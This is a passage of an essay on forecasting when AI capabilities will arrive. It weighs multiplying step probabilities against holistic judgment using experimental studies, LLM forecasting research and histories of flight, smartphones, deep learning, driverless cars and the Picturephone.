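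Comparing one person's two answers avoids this problem. Ben Garfinkel, one of the original reviewers, was surprised that his steps multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's steps multiplied to 44%, but he gave an overall probability of 65%, partly because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

Neither case shows that the higher figure was right. If reviewers all overestimated how powerful AI would become, several of their estimates for individual steps would be too high, and multiplying them would compound the error. For the office agent, if each 70% estimate should have been 60%, the product under independence would fall from 24% to 13%.

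## Experiments on breaking forecasts into parts

Garfinkel got 0.4% from multiplying the steps and a couple of percent from instinct, but nobody will be able to score either answer for decades. To find out which method is more accurate, researchers need questions whose answers they can check. They have tested decomposition on three tasks: estimating an unknown quantity, judging the chance that several events will all happen, and forecasting an event using answers to related questions. Only the second closely resembles multiplying the steps toward an office agent, so good results on the other two are weaker evidence for that method.

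### Estimating quantities

Decomposition has worked best for estimating large, unfamiliar numbers. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people recruited through a University of Oregon newspaper to estimate ten quantities. They randomly assigned people to estimate either a quantity directly or several parts that multiply to give it. They measured error as a ratio, so an estimate of twice or half the true value has an error of 2.

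| Quantity | True value | Typical error, direct | Typical error, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
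| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, though only three of those improvements were clearly more than chance. The median error ratio fell from about 27 to 8.5, roughly a threefold improvement. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the overall gain as about twentyfold, but their figure of 20 is the median difference between the error ratios with and without decomposition. Decomposition made the estimates worse for three of the four small quantities.

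They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed earlier experiments. In one, decomposition cut the typical error for six large and uncertain quantities from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five more familiar quantities in the same experiment, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

MacGregor and Armstrong argue that decomposition works if the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't have a strong positive correlation. If someone overestimates two parts by 20% each, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If they overestimate one by 20% and underestimate the other by 20%, the product is only 4% too low. The question about Argentine immigrants didn't meet the last two conditions, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer itself, and their errors in the parts were not independent.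 The median estimate of one part, the population of the United States, was off by a factor of two.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's running-cost calculation is a decomposition of this kind, but it only partly meets these conditions. The price of an hour on an AI chip is easy to look up, but the number of operations an AGI needs is at least as hard to estimate as the final cost. To get their figure for the brain, they multiplied together two large corrections that both raised it.

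The result is harder to apply to probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong expected decomposition to help with extremely small numbers too, such as the one in 100 million chance that an American will die of botulism next year, but they tested only large ones. A 70% chance that error recovery arrives by the end of 2027 is not extreme in either direction, so people who judge it directly can't be wrong by a factor of 93.

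### Judging events that must all happen

Experiments on joint events more directly support multiplying the probabilities of the parts. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. One bet won if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another won if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, which had a 48% chance of winning, to the single draw, which had a 50% chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance.

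A natural explanation is that people start from the probability of one draw and don't adjust it enough. This would lead them to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. A forecaster who thinks each of the four enablers is likely could easily overestimate the chance of getting all four for the same reason.

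Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that a plausible story makes the problem worse. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, so the combination seemed more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though it was less probable.

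The experiment suggests a risk in listing steps without calculating their combined probability. Someone who describes how memory, tool use and error recovery will improve, and then judges the whole by how convincing it sounds, may give a higher probability than someone who never thought about the steps. The experiment is weaker evidence against holistic judgment based on a trend or a reference class, because a forecaster using either one isn't judging a story.

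Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. They asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% of people gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible. When asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% did. Forecasters may therefore avoid some of the error by imagining a hundred possible futures and counting those in which every advance happens, without multiplying probabilities.

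These experiments don't show that multiplying probabilities would have given the right answer for an AI capability. Bar-Hillel told people the probability of each draw, and the draws were independent. A forecaster thinking about the supplier-review agent doesn't know the individual probabilities or how they depend on one another, so multiplying can replace an estimate that is too high with one that is far too low.

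### Items missing from the list

Multiplying also doesn't account for steps the forecaster left out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this problem in *Fault Trees* (1978), using diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People divided 100% among the branches.

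Other people saw a shortened diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Since those causes still existed, their share should have moved to "all other problems". People with the full diagram had given "all other problems" about 8% and the three missing branches about 39%, so people with the shortened one should have given it about 47%. They gave it only 14%. Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

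The researchers also showed one branch as two separate ones, and people gave the pair more probability than others had given the single branch. Similarly, if a list of enablers replaces "error recovery" with "noticing errors" and "repairing errors", forecasters may see the same difficulty as a larger obstacle.

AI forecasters sometimes add time for difficulties missing from their list of gaps, much like the last branch in the car experiment. Lifland added 5.5 months, and FutureSearch added almost 15. If forecasters overlook missing items as people did in the car experiment, even the larger allowance may be too small. But a forecast can also leave out alternative routes to the capability, which would make the predicted date too late. The car experiment covers only missing causes of failure, so it can't show which kind of omission has the larger effect.

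### Using the links between parts

A forecaster with the right list must still work out how the items affect one another. In *The Sum and Its Parts*, Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas studied a simpler version of this task, in which people forecast the combined sales of two products. Almost 600 students saw 80 periods of past sales and then forecast the next 30 periods, one at a time. Some forecast the total directly, while others forecast one or both products and the researchers added the results.

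The better method depended on how the products were related. The table gives the average error in units sold.

| How sales of the two products moved | Total forecast directly | One person forecast both | Different people forecast each | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89 | 84 | 83 | 71 |
| Together | 124 | 120 | 112 | 98 |
| In opposite directions | 19 | 45 | 59 | 18 |

When the two products' sales moved independently or together, adding separate forecasts for each product worked slightly better than forecasting the total directly, partly because random errors in one forecast cancelled errors in the other. Adding forecasts worked best when different people forecast each product, since one person's errors on the two products tended to go in the same direction. When one product gained whatever the other lost, total sales barely changed and were easy to forecast directly,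 while students who forecast the products separately introduced errors from both forecasts.

In another experiment, the correlation between the two products' sales was useful for forecasting. Suppose lasting changes affect both products, but random fluctuations affect each one separately. If both sell unexpectedly well in the same month, the rise will probably last. Kremer and colleagues found that people failed to detect and use such relationships, so it was better to forecast the total directly.

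This fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that forecasters don't condition enough on earlier successes. The evidence is indirect, because people were adding sales and had to discover the correlation from a chart, whereas someone forecasting an AI agent can at least be told that the enablers share causes.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models' forecasts follow the chain rule. They asked models separately for the probability of one event, the probability of a second event if the first happened, and the probability of both. The product of the first two answers should equal the third. For o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, the mismatch exceeded the researchers' tolerance in 41% of cases with questions from forecasting websites and 66% of cases with questions written from news articles. The tolerance was about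 as large as the error in giving two rival parties chances of winning that add up to 110%.

The same model did better on a looser test. In about 24% of cases, its probability that two events would both happen was well outside the range allowed by its probabilities for each event, for example because it was higher than one of them. So the model had more trouble with conditional probabilities than with the general limits on joint ones.

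Models with more consistent conditional probabilities tended to forecast more accurately, with correlations of about 0.9 on one set of questions and 0.7 on the other. This is partly because better models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to follow other rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, its accuracy did not reliably improve. Their tests also measure only whether the multiplied and direct answers agree, not which is closer to the truth.

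Half of the original 1,000 questions in the benchmark *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined two events, and models had to give a probability for each of the four possible results. Some pairs are nearly independent, such as a record high for American shares and a Spanish victory in the football World Cup, while others are closely related, such as a record high for shares and a recession. The researchers gave none of these questions to human forecasters, because experts' time was expensive. The models didn't have to state conditional probabilities, so their answers can't show whether multiplying those would have improved the forecasts.

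More recent work suggests that consistency improves accuracy only if the forecaster reconsiders the reasons behind the numbers. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, started with forecasts by GPT-5.1 and generated related questions for each. They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and revise the probabilities together. The Brier score, where lower is better, fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, it fell by only 2.7%. An untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but raised the score by 4%.

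The method covers opposites, complete sets of alternatives, and events where one implies another, such as winning an election by at least five points and winning it by at least one. It doesn't cover products of conditional probabilities, but it is still a reason to be careful when resolving a conflict between a product of 24% and an overall estimate of 60%. Rethinking why the two numbers differ is more likely to make them accurate than moving both to a point in the middle so that they agree.

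### Sub-questions as extra information

Forecasters can research several related questions and use the answers as background for a single judgment, instead of multiplying the parts. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested this approach at FutureSearch, the company that took part in the superhuman-coder forecast.

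One experiment used 500 questions about events in the last months of 2025, on subjects such as court cases, regulation and diplomacy. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast each one. Gemini 3 Pro then read these forecasts along with the original research and gave a final probability. It was prompted to use the sub-forecasts if they were helpful but not to rely on them too heavily.

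The sub-questions lowered the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times, the version with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the samples. This is encouraging but just short of the usual 95% standard, and the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

The improvement came from better calibration, meaning that the probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't. In the full set of questions, models had given events an average probability of about 40%, but only 29% occurred, so the sub-questions may have helped mainly by lowering the final model's probabilities.

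The version with sub-questions also had more research, some of it from two days later. A fairer comparison would give the other forecasts the same extra effort, since effort alone can improve a forecast. When Yuan and colleagues ran their GPT-5.1 forecaster ten times on each question and averaged the answers, its Brier score fell by 6.6%. Bosse and colleagues got almost exactly the same improvement from sub-questions, though with different models and questions.

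Telling models to break a forecast into parts, without any new research, has done little to improve their accuracy. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, added different instructions to 100 ForecastBench questions and gave them to models from 2024. They asked models to break an event into components, to estimate the probability for each period before the deadline, or to combine estimates of the main factors. None of these instructions changed the Brier score by more than 0.008, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Breaking an event into components made the models more confident, moving their forecasts further from 50%, but no more accurate.

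Instructions to update explicitly made forecasts less accurate. One was to start with a prior probability and revise it after each piece of evidence, which raised the Brier score by 0.030. Another, written by expert forecasters, was to give two or three related statements and new odds on the main event if each were true. It raised the score by 0.023, even though this test also included two reasoning models. The most promising instruction was to say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, much as Tversky and Kahneman had asked in the heart-attack question, but its effect was not significant in the main analysis.

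These models are two years old, and current ones may handle conditional probabilities better. But the contrast with the FutureSearch experiment makes sense, because researching a sub-question can turn up a court date or a budget vote that changes the answer, while telling a forecaster to think in parts provides no new facts.

### Choosing the right sub-questions

The benefit of breaking a forecast into parts depends on asking the right questions. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can identify in advance the questions their forecasts will depend on. They define a crux as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

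In one experiment, a model wrote nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games, and every pair of forecasts for a game was compared to find the cruxes of their disagreement. The model also predicted the cruxes before it had seen any forecasts. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, it predicted that one crux would be whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts disagreed about things like whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

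The researchers then grouped cruxes with the same meaning and counted the groups that contained both predicted and actual ones. Only 13.4% of groups contained both, compared with 39.2% when the labels were shuffled at random. For 15 events from the forecasting website Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The overlap was lower than in the random shuffle because the predictions were mostly about different subjects from the real disagreements. Asking for more specific cruxes closed about a third of the gap in basketball.

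In both sets, the cruxes a model extracted from one finished forecast were much closer to the real cruxes than the ones it had predicted. Writing a complete forecast before listing its important assumptions may therefore work better than starting with the list.

The study counts every crux equally, so some of the cruxes the models missed may not have mattered much. Most of the models were small, and for the Metaculus events, the model making the predictions didn't have the search results that the forecasts used. Reber and colleagues also cite a separate benchmark, CruxBench, which scores a proposed crux by how much its answer moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, while choosing a moment at random scored 0.007.

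Nobody has run the same test on AI forecasters, but they face a similar problem. A list of enablers is written years in advance, and it may reflect which obstacles are easy to name more than which ones will delay the agent. Sub-questions can still help in that case if forecasters use them only as extra information. If forecasters multiply their probabilities, a badly chosen sub-question directly changes the result.

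### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned forecasters to either multiply conditional probabilities or judge the whole outcome directly, then scored both groups on long-range questions about technology. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, an online essay, points out this gap. It quotes a 2006 review by Michael Lawrence and colleagues, which found that researchers had compared decomposed forecasts with holistic ones "in only a few cases". The successful cases in the review mostly involved splitting sales figures or a similar series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and the effects of special events, which is very different from multiplying the probabilities of ten steps toward AGI.

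The essay proposes that four forecasters divide 70 questions among themselves and spend 20 minutes on each, using multiplication for some and their ordinary methods for the rest. This would take each forecaster under six hours. One commenter objected that people who decompose a question may do better because they think about it longer, which the fixed time limit would partly control for. Another thought that success in sports betting already supported the method, since a team's chance of winning a tournament depends on its chance in each match. But bettors can learn from thousands of earlier matches, and the tournament's rules guarantee that every listed step is necessary.

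Seventy questions would probably be too few to detect even a serious error from ignoring dependence. Suppose four enablers have a 40% chance of all arriving, as in the example with fast and slow worlds, and a forecaster who ignores dependence says 24%. This error raises the expected Brier score by only the square of the difference, or about 0.026. If individual scores vary as much as they did in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, an experiment with 35 questions per method could reliably detect only differences of about 0.11 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.026 would take roughly 600 questions per method, or fewer if different people used the two methods on the same questions.

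The test would be even harder to run with long-range questions about AI. A decade of fast AI progress would resolve many of them the same way, so 600 such questions would provide much less evidence than 600 unrelated ones. Researchers would also have to wait for the answers, or find forecasters who could judge older technologies without knowing how they turned out.

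## What past technologies show

Older technologies let forecasters test their methods without waiting, because we know when the aeroplane and the smartphone arrived. But hindsight makes forecasting them look easier than it was. Anyone who lists the requirements of flight today will list what the Wright brothers built. It helps to rely on what people wrote beforehand and to ask the same questions about each technology: what it required, what forecasters expected, which enabler came last, and which method would have made the best use of the evidence.

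### Powered flight

In September 1901 Wilbur Wright told an audience of engineers in Chicago that a flying machine needed wings to lift it, an engine and propellers to drive it, and a way for the pilot to balance and steer it. He thought other people had more or less solved the first two problems, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved the third.

His list was nearly right, but the wings needed more work than he suggested. The brothers' glider that summer had produced only about a third of the lift they expected. They tested as many as 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and by October 1902 they had a glider that the pilot could balance and steer. No manufacturer would supply a suitable engine, so their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one in about six weeks. The machine flew on 17 December 1903. Although the engine came after the controls, control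 was the last problem that nobody knew how to solve, and solving it largely determined when the machine flew.

Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had put much more effort into engine power. Langley's machine and the Wrights' each weighed about 750 pounds with a pilot, but Langley's engine produced 52 horsepower and theirs produced 12. Langley's machine crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. Langley blamed the launching gear, but the pilot also had no way to level the wings.

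The Wrights could fly with a weak engine because their wings and propellers were efficient. A forecaster who required an engine as powerful as Langley's would have added a condition that flight didn't need. Christiano made the same criticism of the ten steps to AGI.

People who judged the problem as a whole made bad forecasts. After Langley's first crash, the *New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The same month, the astronomer Simon Newcomb asked whether flight was a problem people could never solve. Every earlier attempt at sustained, controlled, powered flight had failed, so the obvious reference class gave a probability near zero. Even Wilbur Wright's overall impression was a much worse guide than his list. He recalled telling his brother in 1901, the year of the Chicago lecture, that people would not fly for fifty years.

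Estimating the time to the missing advance would have worked best for powered flight, but only for a forecaster who knew about the Wright brothers' 1902 glider. Few people outside a small circle of enthusiasts knew about it. People who forecast AI from outside the laboratories may also be unaware of recent progress inside them.

### From the Newton to the smartphone

Apple began selling the Newton MessagePad, a stylus-operated handheld computer, in August 1993 for $699. Its chief executive, John Sculley, had promoted such devices as part of a future industry worth trillions of dollars. Andrew Grove, who ran Intel, had called a wireless communicator in every pocket "a pipe dream driven by greed". Grove was right about the 1990s, though the technology later moved in the direction Sculley predicted. The Newton misread handwriting so often that a newspaper comic strip made fun of it, and Apple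 dropped it in 1998, nine years before the iPhone came out.

A pocket computer for the general public needed fast, low-power chips, a battery that lasted all day, a screen people could operate with their fingers, a mobile data network, and useful software. The chips were the easiest part to forecast. The first iPhone's processor ran at about 20 times the Newton's clock speed, and the phone had about 200 times as much working memory. Doubling every two years would have given a 128-fold increase over the fourteen years between the two devices. Batteries improved much more slowly, but more energy-efficient chips made up for some of the difference.

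Mobile networks grew faster than many experts expected. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Odlyzko cites wireless telephony as a technology whose success surprised even some of its promoters. According to an often-repeated account, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s to expect about 900,000 American mobile phone users by 2000. The actual number that year was more than 100 million.

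The touchscreen had no useful trend line. In the 1980s, researchers built surfaces that sensed several fingers at once, but these remained a curiosity until Apple bought FingerWorks, a small company, in 2005 and designed a phone around the idea. The touchscreen and its software were the last advances the iPhone needed. Faster data and downloadable apps followed in 2008.

Estimating a date for each piece would have worked fairly well in 1993. Chip trends alone suggested the mid-2000s, and a careful forecaster would have added some time for the interface. Multiplying probabilities would also have given a suitably low chance of success by 1998.

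But both methods would have missed the PalmPilot, a $299 electronic organiser that came out in 1996 and sold about a million units in a year and a half. Palm taught customers a simplified alphabet that a slow chip could recognise, and had them connect the device to a desktop computer instead of a wireless network. A forecaster working from the Newton's requirements would have listed ordinary handwriting recognition and wireless networking as enablers, but a useful handheld computer could do without them.

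### Deep learning before 2012

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had its breakthrough in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network whose five best guesses left out the right answer for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

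The central idea was already in use in 1989, when Yann LeCun trained a network of the same general type to read handwritten digits. Recognising ordinary objects required much more data, which Fei-Fei Li's team supplied with ImageNet, introduced in 2009. The contest used about 1.2 million of its labelled pictures.

It also needed faster processors. Researchers at Stanford University reported in 2009 that graphics chips, designed for video games, could train some networks up to 70 times as fast as ordinary processors. The Toronto team's training run took five or six days on two graphics chips. At a seventieth of the speed, it would have taken about a year.

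The remaining enabler was better training methods. A simpler rule for how each artificial neuron responds to its inputs made training faster. Another method, *dropout*, switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, so the network can't rely on memorising its examples.

The ImageNet pictures and the graphics chips were both available by 2010, yet the winners of the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011 didn't use deep networks. Better training methods and a team willing to write the software that combined everything came last. Lists of what made a technology possible seldom include the work of combining the parts, although it can take years when most of a field is doing something else.

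There were few dated forecasts to check. Most computer-vision researchers hand-designed the features their programs looked for, and many regarded neural networks as a dead end. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued since the 1970s that AI was mainly short of computing power. He was largely right about the cause, but no one could have used his argument to predict that the breakthrough would come in 2012.

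Extrapolating from earlier ImageNet results would not have predicted the 15.3% error rate that won the 2012 contest. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. If it had kept falling by 2.4 percentage points a year, it would not have dropped below 15.3% until the 2016 contest. Two years of results are a poor basis for a trend, but a longer series would have failed too, because it would have measured progress in a method that was about to be surpassed.

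A forecaster who followed the separate advances had a better clue. In 2011 a Swiss group used graphics chips to train a deep network that recognised traffic signs more accurately than people did. This was a good reason to expect a break in the ImageNet trend, though it didn't show when the break would come. Everyone then switched to deep networks, and by 2015 the winning error rate had fallen below 4%. Extrapolation is safer while the whole field is improving one approach than when a new approach is about to replace it.

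### What carmakers promised

Driverless cars are the closest of these cases to an office agent. On 16 August 2016, Ford announced that it would deliver a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing services, in high volume, in 2021. Ford specified "level 4" in its press release (reprinted in Electrek, 2016), meaning that the car needs no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions. Korosec (2016) reported in *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021* that Ford would do this by expanding its Silicon Valley laboratory and buying or investing in start-ups. BMW and Volvo were also aiming for 2021, and nearly three dozen companies were developing the technology, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*.

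All three carmakers missed the date, like most of the people on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list of self-driving predictions. In 2022 Ford closed Argo AI, the company it had been funding to build the system.

The promises made about self-driving cars in 2016 had some basis. The cars already had laser sensors, detailed maps and software that coped with ordinary traffic. In October 2015 a Google car had taken a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin with nobody else on board. Developers still had to handle rare situations, reduce the cost and persuade regulators.

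Doubters could point to a Carnegie Mellon University car that steered itself for 98% of a journey across the United States in 1995. Two decades later nobody could buy a driverless car, so the last 2% was evidently much harder than the rest.

Proving that driverless cars are safe would also take a long time. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, says it had completed 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026.

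The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He argues that people go wrong by assuming that research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment all move at the same speed. He published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and reviewed them in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Driverless taxi service in the United States | Brooks in 2018: no earlier than | What had happened by late 2026 |
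|---|---|---|
| One major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, and Cruise began charging for night rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Ten major cities, over larger areas | 2025 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and 13 areas by November 2026 |
| Fifty of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Far off |
| One major city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | Waymo's passengers already choose both, within its service areas |

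Brooks was much closer than Ford on how fast services would spread, but looks several years too pessimistic in the last row. Brooks hasn't scored that prediction yet, and maintains that a car with remote human helpers isn't what the industry had promised. "No earlier than" predictions are also easier to get right than full forecasts, because they don't give a most likely date and still count as correct if the technology never arrives.

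### The slow work on rare situations

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service and closed it in December 2024. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, January 2024) described sceptics as feeling vindicated because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. Waymo kept expanding, however, so Cruise's troubles did not show that the technology had failed.

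Waymo's cars still get help from people. According to Brooks, customer agents answer passengers' calls, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. This is an alternative route in the sense used earlier, because a company doesn't have to teach its cars to handle every rare situation if they can recognise that something is odd and ask a person.

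That works as long as the cars don't all request help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sometimes requested confirmation first, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked busy junctions. A company with enough staff for an average day can have far too few when a single event causes thousands of rare situations at once.

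Waymo's problems with freeway construction zones have been harder to fix. After several incidents in May 2026, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. It recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June (Slashdot, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*, 2026) and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another car tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

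California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo again paused freeway rides everywhere. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

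Driverless taxis, however, now carry passengers on city streets. Waymo says it gives more than half a million rides a week. It calculates that, through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

Independent evidence also shows a reduction in crashes, though a smaller one. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the American insurers' safety institute IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than people's. Waymo had only begun driverless trips there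 in 2024, so that result is based on few miles.

Researchers can't make the same comparison for other large operators because Waymo is the only one that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Even for Waymo, the institute had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes.

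Crash rates also leave out some of what regulators care about. Waymo says the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't appear in these figures. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from miles driven by older versions. Reimer also expects the public to demand that automated vehicles be far safer than human drivers. The standard for public acceptance may therefore be much higher than the one engineers had in mind in 2016.

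### Which method would have helped in 2016

A trend could have supported the carmakers' forecasts. Companies testing in California had to report how often a human driver took over from the software. Google's cars went about 1,250 miles between takeovers in 2015 and about 5,000 in 2016. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. If the distance between takeovers had kept quadrupling every year, it would have reached 500,000 miles in early 2020.

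The distance between takeovers didn't keep quadrupling. By 2019 it was about 13,200 miles, having grown less than 40% a year since 2016. At that rate it would reach 500,000 miles around 2031, eleven years later than if it had kept quadrupling. Neither date is a serious forecast of safe driving, because many takeovers would not have led to a crash and companies had some freedom in deciding which ones to report. But the eleven-year difference shows how risky it is to extrapolate from early progress, which comes largely from fixing common problems. Rare problems take longer to find.

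Suppose a forecaster in 2016 had listed five requirements for driverless cars: cheap enough sensors, software for ordinary driving, software for rare situations, permission from regulators and a workable business. If the forecaster gave each a 75% chance of being met by the end of 2021, given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of meeting all five would be 24%. Ford missed its target of high-volume production by 2021, so 24% would have been a good forecast for that target, with a Brier score of 0.06. But Waymo opened a small public service in quiet suburbs in October 2020, so 24% would have scored a much worse 0.58 as a forecast of any public driverless taxi service.

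Most of these requirements were easier to meet in a sunny suburb with wide roads, and Waymo could afford to run a service at a loss. The forecaster should therefore have made separate estimates for a small service and a national one. Estimating durations would have helped with the national estimate, because the forecaster would have had to consider how long it would take to handle rare situations. The 1995 journey was a good reason to expect this to take a long time, although no data in 2016 could have shown whether it would take five years or fifteen.

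### The Picturephone and the problem of selection

Flight, smartphones, deep learning and driverless taxis have all arrived in some form. People remember them because they arrived, so these examples can't show how often technologies that need several advances at once succeed.

AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen, is a counterexample. AT&T showed an early version at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and began commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970, at a price of $160 a month, roughly $1,300 in today's money. The company expected a million sets to be in use by 1980. The service never had more than about 500 subscribers, and AT&T gave up on it during the 1970s.

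AT&T's Picturephone failed even though its cameras, screens and switching equipment worked. The price was too high, a set was of little use until other people had one, and many people didn't want callers to see them at home. An engineer listing the technical enablers in 1970 could have ticked every item and still been wrong about whether the product would succeed. Extrapolating the growth of ordinary telephones would have been no better. The best evidence was AT&T's trial of public Picturephone booths in three cities from 1964, which tested the whole product and attracted very few customers.

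Video calls did become common some forty years later. They ran on laptops, phones and internet connections that people had already bought for other purposes, so an extra call cost almost nothing. A forecast that video calls would never become common would also have been wrong.

The *New York Times* prediction about flight shows that judging the whole isn't always safer than listing parts, and Ford's case shows that a working demonstration doesn't guarantee the rest will follow quickly. But five cases can't establish which method is usually better. A method no better than a coin toss would come out ahead in all five about once in 32 tries, and the people who chose these cases and decided what counted as an enabler already knew the outcomes. Fixed lists of old forecasts are less open to this kind of selection because they include the failures.

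### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of experts judge their accuracy. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

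About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap missile defence. A complete list is valuable because it includes failures like these, which popular histories tend to leave out.

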